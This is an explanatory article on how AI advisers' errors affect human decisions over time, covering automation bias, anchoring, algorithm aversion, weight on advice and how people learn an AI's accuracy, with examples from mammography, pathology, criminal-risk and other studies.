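# How AI errors affect human decision quality over many AI-assisted decisions

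## What repeated AI-assisted decisions are and how an AI error can affect them

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system recommends an answer or an action and a person makes the final choice. Some people, such as doctors who read scans, can make many of these decisions a day with the same system. An error by the system can lead the person to a worse decision. It can also change the person in ways that affect their later decisions, including those they make without AI.

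In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) and decides for each woman whether to recall her for further tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in screening. The software can replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise both read the mammogram, sort mammograms by expected risk before anyone reads them, or give its assessment to a radiologist who is about to decide. In the last case the software is an AI adviser, which means that it makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision.

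Suppose a radiologist uses AI software every day. The software marks any area it rates as suspicious and recommends a recall, and it leaves the image unmarked if it finds nothing. One day it marks a harmless overlap of tissue in an image that the radiologist would have called normal on his own. Seeing the mark, he looks again, decides that the area is a little dense, and recalls the patient. She comes back for an ultrasound, and perhaps a biopsy, and turns out to be healthy. By then he has read several hundred more images. He may learn the result, or it may stay with another clinic, in which case he may remember the mark as correct.

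Researchers call his change of mind a negative consultation, in which a person who was right alone switches to a wrong answer after seeing AI advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. Experience protects against this only partly, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. If the biopsy result reaches the radiologist, it gives him ground-truth feedback, which is information about the correct answer received after the decision.

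Decision quality is how often, or how closely, a person's final decisions match the correct answer or the best available outcome. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the person has the AI's advice. Unaided performance is how well the person decides without that advice.

Everyday speech often treats trust and reliance as the same thing, but trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, adopt a standard definition of trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance means following the system's advice. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Calibration is how closely a person's view of the AI's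 reliability matches its actual reliability.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the AI did not flag

The needless recall was an error of commission because the radiologist acted on wrong advice. It would have been an error of omission if the image had contained a small cancer that the software failed to mark, and the radiologist had passed over a shadow he would have caught alone. Skitka defines the two errors in much the same way in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it.

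Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six. Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges, missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student followed none of the wrong recommendations, while 23.1% followed all six. The trials lasted a little over an hour in total, so the study shows how people use an imperfect aid in one sitting, but not over a year.

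The same experiment is good evidence that trust and reliance are different, so asking people how much they trust an AI adviser is a poor substitute for observing what they do when it is wrong. The aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated only about 82%. Most of them still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

Which kind of error is more common seems to depend on the task. Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who prescribed drugs with faulty computer alerts made 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant only when the task was simple and participants were interrupted. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people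 who had no alerts.

Omissions are also harder to learn from. In the screening case, a needless recall becomes apparent when further tests find nothing. A missed cancer may not be found until the next round of screening, and the radiologist who missed it may never hear of it.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines how a missing mark can lead to a missed cancer, using an earlier generation of mammography software that only pointed at areas worth a look. The person reading the mammogram may stop searching too soon, or may treat the missing mark as evidence of health, although the designers didn't intend it that way. Readers may also become stricter about unmarked shadows, and wait to see whether the software marks a doubtful one before recalling the patient. Some of this is sensible. If unmarked images usually show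 no cancer, a reader can reasonably learn to rely on the absence of marks, but will still miss the exceptions.

Alberdi and colleagues also draw on Joachim Meyer's distinction between "compliance", which means acting on a warning, and "reliance", which means doing nothing when no warning comes. Most later writers use "reliance" for both.

### Automation bias, complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

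Commission and omission describe what went wrong with a decision. Researchers have several names for the cause and do not always use them consistently.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. The radiologist who sees the harmless outline of the tissue but trusts the mark over his own eyes shows this bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the original definition, in which people use the automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully, which can lead to errors of either kind.

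Complacency is reduced monitoring or checking of a system that has seemed reliable. For example, after weeks without a visible failure, a radiologist might only glance at images the AI hasn't marked. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish automation bias from complacency. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, ties automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Romeo and Conti note the disagreement and then treat the terms as interchangeable, which hides a practical difference. A radiologist can miss a cancer that the AI didn't mark because he never looked at that part of the image, or because he saw the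 shadow but dismissed it since it was unmarked. Looking longer helps in the first case but does little in the second.

The word "complacency" also implies blame, so some researchers object to it. Alberdi and colleagues cite the argument that operators often know their tool is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks. In their own mammography study, readers' decisions got worse in ways that could occur even if readers openly said they mistrusted the software.

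Anchoring occurs when a value or answer that someone sees first shifts their later judgement more than its information justifies. For example, a radiologist who would have given an image a suspicion score of 20 out of 100 on his own might settle on 50 after the software displays 80. A score from a colleague or any other source could have the same effect, so anchoring is not specific to machines. Because anchoring depends on order, the software's score cannot anchor the radiologist's first judgement if he writes down his own score before seeing it, though he may still defer to the software afterwards out of automation bias.

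Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency and leads to underreliance. People reject an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it err, when they would accept the same or worse advice from another person. For example, the radiologist learns that the biopsy was clean, and a week later he dismisses the AI's mark on a real cancer, though he would have taken the same mark seriously from a colleague. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and this opposite tendency. One false mark could lead the same reader to rely on the AI too much or too little, depending partly on whether he finds out that it was false.

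### Joint accuracy as a sum of two parts

A short identity keeps these effects in order. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let *c* be the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and *k* the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is wrong. Joint accuracy *Q* is then

*Q = a·c + (1 − a)·k*

The first term counts the cases where the AI and the person's final decision were both right. The second counts the cases where the AI was wrong but the person's final decision was right. Underreliance lowers *c*, and overreliance lowers *k*.

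If *a* = 0.85, *c* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.50, then *Q* = 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.8075 + 0.075 = 0.8825. Over 2,000 images, the AI is right on 1,700, and the radiologist decides 1,615 of those correctly. The AI is wrong on the other 300, and he decides 150 of those correctly, for a total of 1,765 correct decisions. If he had copied the AI every time, *c* would be 1, *k* would be 0, and he would have made 1,700 correct decisions.

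A small drop in *c* can lower *Q* more than a larger drop in *k*, because a good AI is right most of the time. If *k* falls from 0.50 to 0.30, *Q* drops to 0.8525, but if *c* falls from 0.95 to 0.90, *Q* drops to 0.84. A radiologist who becomes a little too suspicious of a good system can therefore lower *Q* more than one who becomes much too trusting.

Skitka's averages fit the same scheme. Her aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88, so *c* was about 0.94. They got 5.64 of the 12 events where it failed right, so *k* was 0.47. This is slightly high, because she counted any response to an unprompted event as noticing it. Together these give *Q* = 0.887, against 0.837 for the students without the aid, so students did better with the aid overall even though it caused errors they would rarely have made alone.

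A one-time test of an AI system, in which developers run it on a fixed set of cases and count the right answers, measures only *a*. It can't measure *c* and *k* because no person takes part, and both depend on who is using the system. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall, and by 9.6 points among students, after they saw wrong AI feedback. When the feedback was right, students gained about as much as the whole group did (13.0 points against 13.4). Everyone used the same AI, but *k* fell more for students than for the group as a whole.

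They can also change with experience. The radiologist's *k* may gradually fall between January and June even if the software's *a* stays the same, so *a* alone is a weak basis for choosing between two systems.

The identity is true by definition, so it holds whatever people do and does not explain why *c* or *k* changes. It also weights all errors equally, although in screening a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary ultrasound.

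### How one error reaches later decisions

This morning's false mark, or a long run of such errors, can affect the radiologist's later decisions in four ways. First, he may come to think the software is more reliable than it is, or less. Second, his experience with the software affects how long he looks at an image before accepting its result. Third, his own judgement can shift, so that after seeing many marks on harmless dense tissue, he begins to find such tissue suspicious even in images the software hasn't processed. Fourth, his unaided skill may fade as he relies on the software to find cancers, so that he catches fewer when the software is down.

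The loss of skill can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes. It makes the AI's later mistakes more harmful, because a reader who can no longer find a cancer alone will not catch one that the software misses.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of these concerns are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which engineers had automated routine control and left a human operator to monitor it and step in when something failed. Bainbridge argued that this gave people a job they could not do well. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that operators would not monitor a system properly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Unused skills also deteriorate, so a formerly expert operator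 may be a novice when an emergency comes. She also considered computers that only give advice, and remarked that an operator who follows it "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It described two of the four routes, checking effort and unaided skill, decades before anyone could test them on AI advisers. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

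The experiments began in the 1990s, mostly in aviation. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the "misuse" of automation (relying on it too much) from its "disuse" (ignoring it), and Mosier, Skitka and others introduced the term "automation bias" for what they saw pilots do in simulated flights. Medical researchers later took up the idea.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, treats automation bias as a present risk to people's ability to decide for themselves. The report says that evidence of this bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels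 suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The report also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

Little is known beyond this. Few studies follow the same people for long, and outside researchers have limited access to data on how people use these systems. Without such evidence, Bengio and colleagues note, it is difficult to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide.

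## How wrong advice changes a single decision

When the software marks a harmless patch of tissue, the radiologist may already have a view of the image. He sees the mark and may look for evidence for or against it. Then he weighs what he has and decides.

When software wrongly marks part of a mammogram as suspicious, automation bias does harm mainly by cutting short the radiologist's search for evidence. A radiologist who sees the mark and stops looking has nothing to weigh against it, and so follows it by default. Anchoring affects how the radiologist weighs the evidence. A radiologist can examine the tissue properly, form a view, and still settle on a score closer to the software's than the evidence justifies. In either case the radiologist orders a needless recall, and the hospital's records don't show which bias caused it.

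People can also check an AI's suggestion and still miss the error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the label-checking experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants saw a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, together with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and said whether the figure was right. Each person checked ten tables, which took roughly nine minutes in total. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted several types of error. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the accounting rules. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 seconds against 55). Telling people to check more carefully won't do much about errors they can't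 recognise.

### Weight on advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

*weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)*

In the earlier example, the radiologist's own score was 20, the software displayed 80, and he settled on 50. His weight on advice was therefore (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the software, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted its score. If he had reacted against the software and lowered his score to 5, the weight would have been −0.25.

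The best weight to give advice depends on how large the adviser's errors are compared with the person's. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is *p*² / (*p*² + *s*²), where *p* is the typical size of the person's error and *s* the typical size of the adviser's. When the two are equal, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging cancels some of the error. An adviser whose errors are half as large as the person's deserves a weight of 0.8. People often give advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm moved about 54% of the way.

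Weight on advice can't be calculated without the initial judgement. Suppose the records show only that the software displayed 80 and the radiologist entered 50. If he would have said 20 on his own, his weight on advice was 0.5. If he would have said 50 anyway, it was 0. If he would have said 60, he moved away from the advice and the weight was −0.5. Researchers can estimate the average shift by using a comparison group that never sees the advice, but they can't tell how much the advice changed this radiologist's judgement of this image.

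Some real systems don't record a person's own judgment before showing them the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. An official sees the rating and then confirms or modifies it. Officials reportedly disagree with the algorithm 3.2% of the time. Without the officials' own prior ratings, nobody can tell how often the algorithm changed their minds, so the low rate may or may not reflect blind obedience.

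A smaller problem is that the formula divides by zero when the initial judgement equals the advice, and when the two are very close, a tiny change can give a huge weight. Some researchers therefore use a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance from the initial to the final judgement by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final judgement to the advice. However, this version loses the direction of the change. A radiologist who dropped from 20 to 0 after seeing advice of 80 would score 0.2, as if he had moved slightly towards the advice.

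### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used this bounded version, along with a regression, to study pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25%. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

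The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience. They judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest, so participants saw errors that a real system had made.

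On average, the AI made participants' estimates more accurate. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.55 percentage points when participants worked alone to 11.74 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.29 to 12.23.

The researchers then counted negative consultations, treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, the AI was wrong and the participant switched from a correct unaided answer to a wrong one. In another 29, the AI was right and the participant switched from wrong to right. More of these switches did harm than good, even though average error went down. This can happen because small improvements reduce the average error even when they don't move an estimate across 25%.

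The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist's first estimate was wrong. When pathologists were right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, they must have abandoned their correct estimate more than 7% of the time.

The regression predicts the assisted estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate (coefficient 0.55) and the AI's estimate (0.44). Even a moderate weight like this on the AI's estimate can cause a negative consultation. For example, a pathologist might correctly put a sample at 20% and then see an AI estimate of 40%. If she moves 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate, she still gives her own slightly more weight, but she ends at about 29% and passes an unsuitable sample for sequencing, which may then give a false negative.

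The coefficient probably overstates the AI's influence, though. No group did both rounds without the AI, and one person's two estimates of the same image, made two weeks apart, will differ anyway. The second estimate and the AI's estimate both follow the true percentage to some extent, so they would be correlated even if the pathologist hadn't seen the AI's estimate. Some of the 38 negative consultations may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between a pathologist's two estimates.

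Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. Across all images, reliance was higher under time pressure, with a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54 on the bounded scale, and the coefficient on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Part of that rise could again come from the design, since hurried first estimates were less accurate and so predicted the later ones less well.

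More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this result was borderline statistically significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence before seeing it. People who rely on AI less can also miss good advice, so neither result means that confident people use it better.

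Confidence in the *assisted* estimate showed the opposite pattern, with each extra point associated with 0.08 more reliance among the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people align with the AI more when its presence reassures them. But people could just as well feel surer of an answer because it matches the AI's.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

If the AI's answer comes first, the person may never form an independent view. In two earlier experiments, Agudo and colleagues tested whether the order matters, giving each person only a few criminal cases.

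In one study, 150 people in Spain read witness testimonies about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw a rating from a supposed AI system, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The AI's ratings matched the testimonies for the first two defendants and contradicted them for the third.

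On that last case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, against 36.8% of those who had already seen it. That difference mostly reflects whether people had seen the wrong advice. Once both groups had seen it, 43.2% of those who judged first were right, against 34.2% of those who saw the AI first, a gap that chance could easily explain. Committing to an answer first didn't protect people much, and the number with the right answer in that group fell from 49 to 32 once the wrong rating appeared.

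Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up endorsing the AI's wrong rating, while 58 gave the right one. The remaining 67 settled on "medium", a compromise between the AI's rating and the one the testimonies supported. A study that counted only full acceptance of wrong advice would miss these 67 people.

The second experiment had 260 participants, who judged nine cases and gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimonies suggested innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28.2. When the testimonies suggested guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The two groups again did about equally well when they confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Of those who judged first, 31.3% were right on all three cases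 where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Correct advice had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the AI's rating before judging got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. In the second experiment, the difference was not significant.

### Whether following AI advice is anchoring

None of this shows that people were wrong to move towards the AI, because ignoring an adviser that is usually right would make their decisions worse overall. To demonstrate anchoring, a researcher has to show that people moved further than the adviser's apparent reliability justified.

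*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines anchoring in much this way. In its model, a person takes the prior odds, the odds from the case data and the odds from the AI's output, raises each to a power, and multiplies the results. If all the powers equal 1, the person weighs the information correctly. In anchoring, the power on the AI's output is greater than 1.

Their experiments used a simpler measure, how often people agreed with the AI. In the first, which took 27 minutes on average, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using facts such as study hours and past failures. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true. In the 36 test cases it was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants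 had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. On the reversed predictions, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers' explanation is that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but stop too soon when they have too little time.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling the effect anchoring bias. He contrasts the experiment with Tversky and Kahneman's classic one, in which a rigged wheel stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on the estimate is an error. By contrast, a prediction from an AI that was right in 85% of the practice cases seems very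 informative. The participants believed what the experimenters told them, which was false for the test cases.

A calculation with the experimenters' own model supports him. Suppose a participant thinks, from the student's record, that a pass is three times as likely as a fail, but the AI predicts a fail. If she believes the AI is 85% accurate, its prediction favours a fail by 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 5.7 to 3 for a fail, a probability of about 65%, so she should switch. If she had known that the AI was right only 58.3% of the time, its prediction would have favoured a fail by about 1.4 to 1, too little to outweigh the student's record, and she should have stayed with a pass. So a negative consultation can occur even when every power in the model is exactly 1.

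The anchoring account has some support, though. Participants disagreed with the AI more when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. They had heard the same claim about its accuracy in both cases, so that claim alone can't explain the difference. Rastogi and colleagues also ran a second experiment, with 479 people and sessions of about half an hour, in which participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, people who worked without it were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its answer and had the same 25 seconds made less use of what they knew, and were right only 37.5% of the time.

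Still, neither result proves that people gave the AI too much weight. With more time, people can learn more from the student's record, and someone who weighs information correctly should then rely on the record more. Someone who falsely believes that the AI is 85% accurate should also give up some correct answers. Collins adds that a count of disagreements can't show whether people adjust away from the AI's answer or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. He also notes that the effect of time in the first experiment was barely distinguishable from zero, and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

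Part of the disagreement is over the word "bias". The experimenters treat stopping short as a possibly rational trade-off between time and accuracy, and Collins agrees that anchoring can be a sensible shortcut. He goes further, saying that people usually give AI too little weight, and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

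The pathology data don't settle the question either. The coefficient on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Pathologists seem to have told good advice from bad, though the bad advice still influenced them somewhat. Some influence may be reasonable, because a pathologist who can't be certain which advice is bad should give all of it some weight. The lack of a group that worked unaided in both rounds also makes these figures harder to interpret.

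In a better experiment, researchers would tell participants the AI's true accuracy and vary two things independently: whether people see the AI's number before or after the evidence, and whether they are told the number is random. Everyone who saw a real prediction would end up with the same information, so people who only weigh information should reach the same answers in either order. They should also ignore a random number. Final answers that lean towards whatever came first, or towards a number people know is random, would show anchoring. Agudo's first experiment comes closest to testing order, though everyone in it read the testimonies first. In the final answers, given after both groups had seen the AI's wrong rating, 43.2% of those who judged before seeing it and 36.8% of those who saw it before judging were right, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 150 people.

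### Remedies that act on a single decision

The easiest remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick response and makes people think the case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less than those who saw it first, although it still influenced both groups to some extent. The result is more hopeful than the one Agudo's team got with their criminal cases.

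A judgement made before seeing the AI's advice leaves a record, even if it doesn't protect the person who makes it. A hospital or court could then measure how far people move toward the advice (weight on advice) and count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one (negative consultations). It could also, as Agudo and colleagues propose, let the person decide first, use the AI as a second opinion, and send disagreements to someone else.

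Extra time helps less than the first student experiment suggests. In the second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave four groups the AI's predictions and an average of 17.5 seconds per case. One group had 17.5 seconds for every case, and another had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The other two had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these also saw a label with the AI's confidence. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all four groups, no better than the 61.9% accuracy of people who worked alone with 25 seconds per case.

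The label made a difference when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People who had both the extra time and the label were right in 43.8% of these cases, compared with 36.2% to 37.5% in the other three groups. Extra time without the label made almost no difference. No group had the label without the extra time, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Extra time alone may even have done harm, because the group that had it agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions (84%, against about 88% in the groups with constant or random time). The researchers suspect that long pauses on only the weakest predictions made the AI look worse than it was.

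Another idea is to make disagreement easier. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. In the terms of the joint accuracy identity, *k* fell and *c* rose, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Beck and colleagues found that accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement, at 68% against 66%, and no different once they controlled for who the participants were and how long they took. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

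Designers most readily turn to explanations as a remedy, on the theory that people who can see the AI's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which one participant reported sometimes spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. But participants said they used the explanations less when the AI was wrong (48.1%), which is when checking matters most, than when it was right (55.5%).

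The average effects of explanations are disappointing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed (*c*) from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not reliably change the share of wrong advice that they overrode (*k*), which went from 40.0% to 37.7%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, but their confidence went up. The AI's own accuracy was about 76%, so these people were giving its answers too little weight, and the explanations didn't fix that. Nurse-scheduling users in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as much advice as before.

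Explanations can also increase negative consultations, in which a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with AI advice and varied whether the advice came with an explanation of the factors behind it. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But greater transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers only measured trust and responsibility and did not vary them, so the evidence for this harmful effect is correlational. They found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to a right one. To find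 out whether explanations help, a designer would have to count switches in both directions, since users may trust the system more even when their decisions get worse.

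## How people learn, or fail to learn, how often the AI is wrong

How much weight an AI's advice deserves depends on the AI's accuracy, which its users often don't know. The students in Skitka's study, for example, thought their aid was less accurate than it was. A radiologist may have an accuracy figure from the manufacturer, but it comes from other hospitals' patients. He has to learn from his own cases how often the software is wrong, which requires knowing the right answers.

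### The Bayesian benchmark

Researchers compare human learning with that of an ideal learner, who starts with some belief about the AI's accuracy and revises it by Bayes' rule each time the AI proves right or wrong. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the ideal learner's belief is

*belief = (S·p0 + s) / (S + s + f)*

where *p0* is the prior belief, meaning the accuracy the learner expected at the start, and *S* is the strength of that belief, counted in cases. Suppose the radiologist expects the software to be right 80% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if he had already seen ten cases, eight of them successes. He then sees two successes and three failures. His belief should now be (10 × 0.8 + 2) / (10 + 2 + 3) = 10/15, or 0.667.

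The same five cases would lower his estimate to 0.514 if his prior were weak (*S* = 2), but only to 0.781 if it were very firm (*S* = 100). All three answers are consistent with Bayes' rule, so a belief that hardly moves is a mistake only if the person had no good grounds for being so sure.

A failure should also change a favourable belief about the AI more than a success does. Starting from 0.8 with *S* = 10, one success raises the belief to 0.818, while one failure lowers it to 0.727. The failure changes the belief four times as much because it is more surprising. So a person who reacts more strongly to an AI's errors than to its successes isn't necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

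The formula assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same, though a software update could change it. On that assumption, the order of the successes and failures doesn't matter. Even an ideal learner needs time to correct a wrong prior. If the software is actually right 60% of the time, the radiologist's belief should fall on average from 0.80 to 0.70 after ten cases, and to 0.64 after 40.

### How far beliefs move after feedback

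*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this benchmark. The researchers gave 240 adults in the United States ten questions in each of three tasks. They scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

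To find each person's *S* for the formula, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct, and what if it were incorrect. The formula sets the gap between these two beliefs at 1/(*S* + 1). Someone who says 81.8% and 72.7% has a gap of about 0.091, which gives an *S* of 10.

People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The slope, which would be 1 for an ideal learner, was 0.52 among people whose answers about *S* passed strict checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules. After a first failure, the radiologist with the 80% prior should lower his belief to 72.7%, but moving half as far would leave it at 76.4%.

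People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. These beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next.

The half-step result depends on the estimates of *S*, which come from people's answers to two hypothetical questions. People may overestimate how much one result would sway them. If so, their estimated *S* would be too low and the benchmark steps too large, which would make sensible learners look slow. Many people also gave unusable answers, and the researchers had to assume a value for some of them.

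Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 decisions in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that few individual belief reports moved about half as far as the benchmark. After feedback, 67.3% of reports did not move, and about 9% moved by less than five percentage points. The slope was 0.494 across all reports comparable with the benchmark, but 0.949 among those that moved.

The researchers warn against concluding that people ignore feedback two times in three and learn almost perfectly from the rest, because a report is only a measurement of a belief. Someone with a firm prior might move from 80% to 80.2% after a success and leave the slider where it was. Others round to the nearest ten, or change their report only when their view has shifted enough to seem worth the trouble. After 30 rounds of the same question, some may just be tired.

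Rounding also distorts the figure for reports that moved. Suppose a person's belief falls by two points after each of five failures, but he reports it only in steps of ten. His first four reports stay the same and the fifth drops by ten points. Judged by his reports, he learned nothing from the first four failures and five times as much as he really did from the fifth. So we can't use the 0.949 to judge how well people learn when they do learn.

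Some of the unchanged reports probably did reflect unchanged beliefs, though. A few participants never changed their report in any of the 30 trials, even though the feedback they saw was as far from their beliefs as everyone else's. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy in each task were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end, while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Rounding can hide a change of one or two points, but it can't easily hide the change that ten outcomes should produce. For example, a person who expects 70% accuracy with *S* = 10 and then sees the AI get only three out of ten grammar questions right should lower their estimate to 50%. These participants may have learned without bothering to report it. To rule that out, researchers have to look at what people do the next time the AI gives advice.

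### Conversations with an AI that is always wrong

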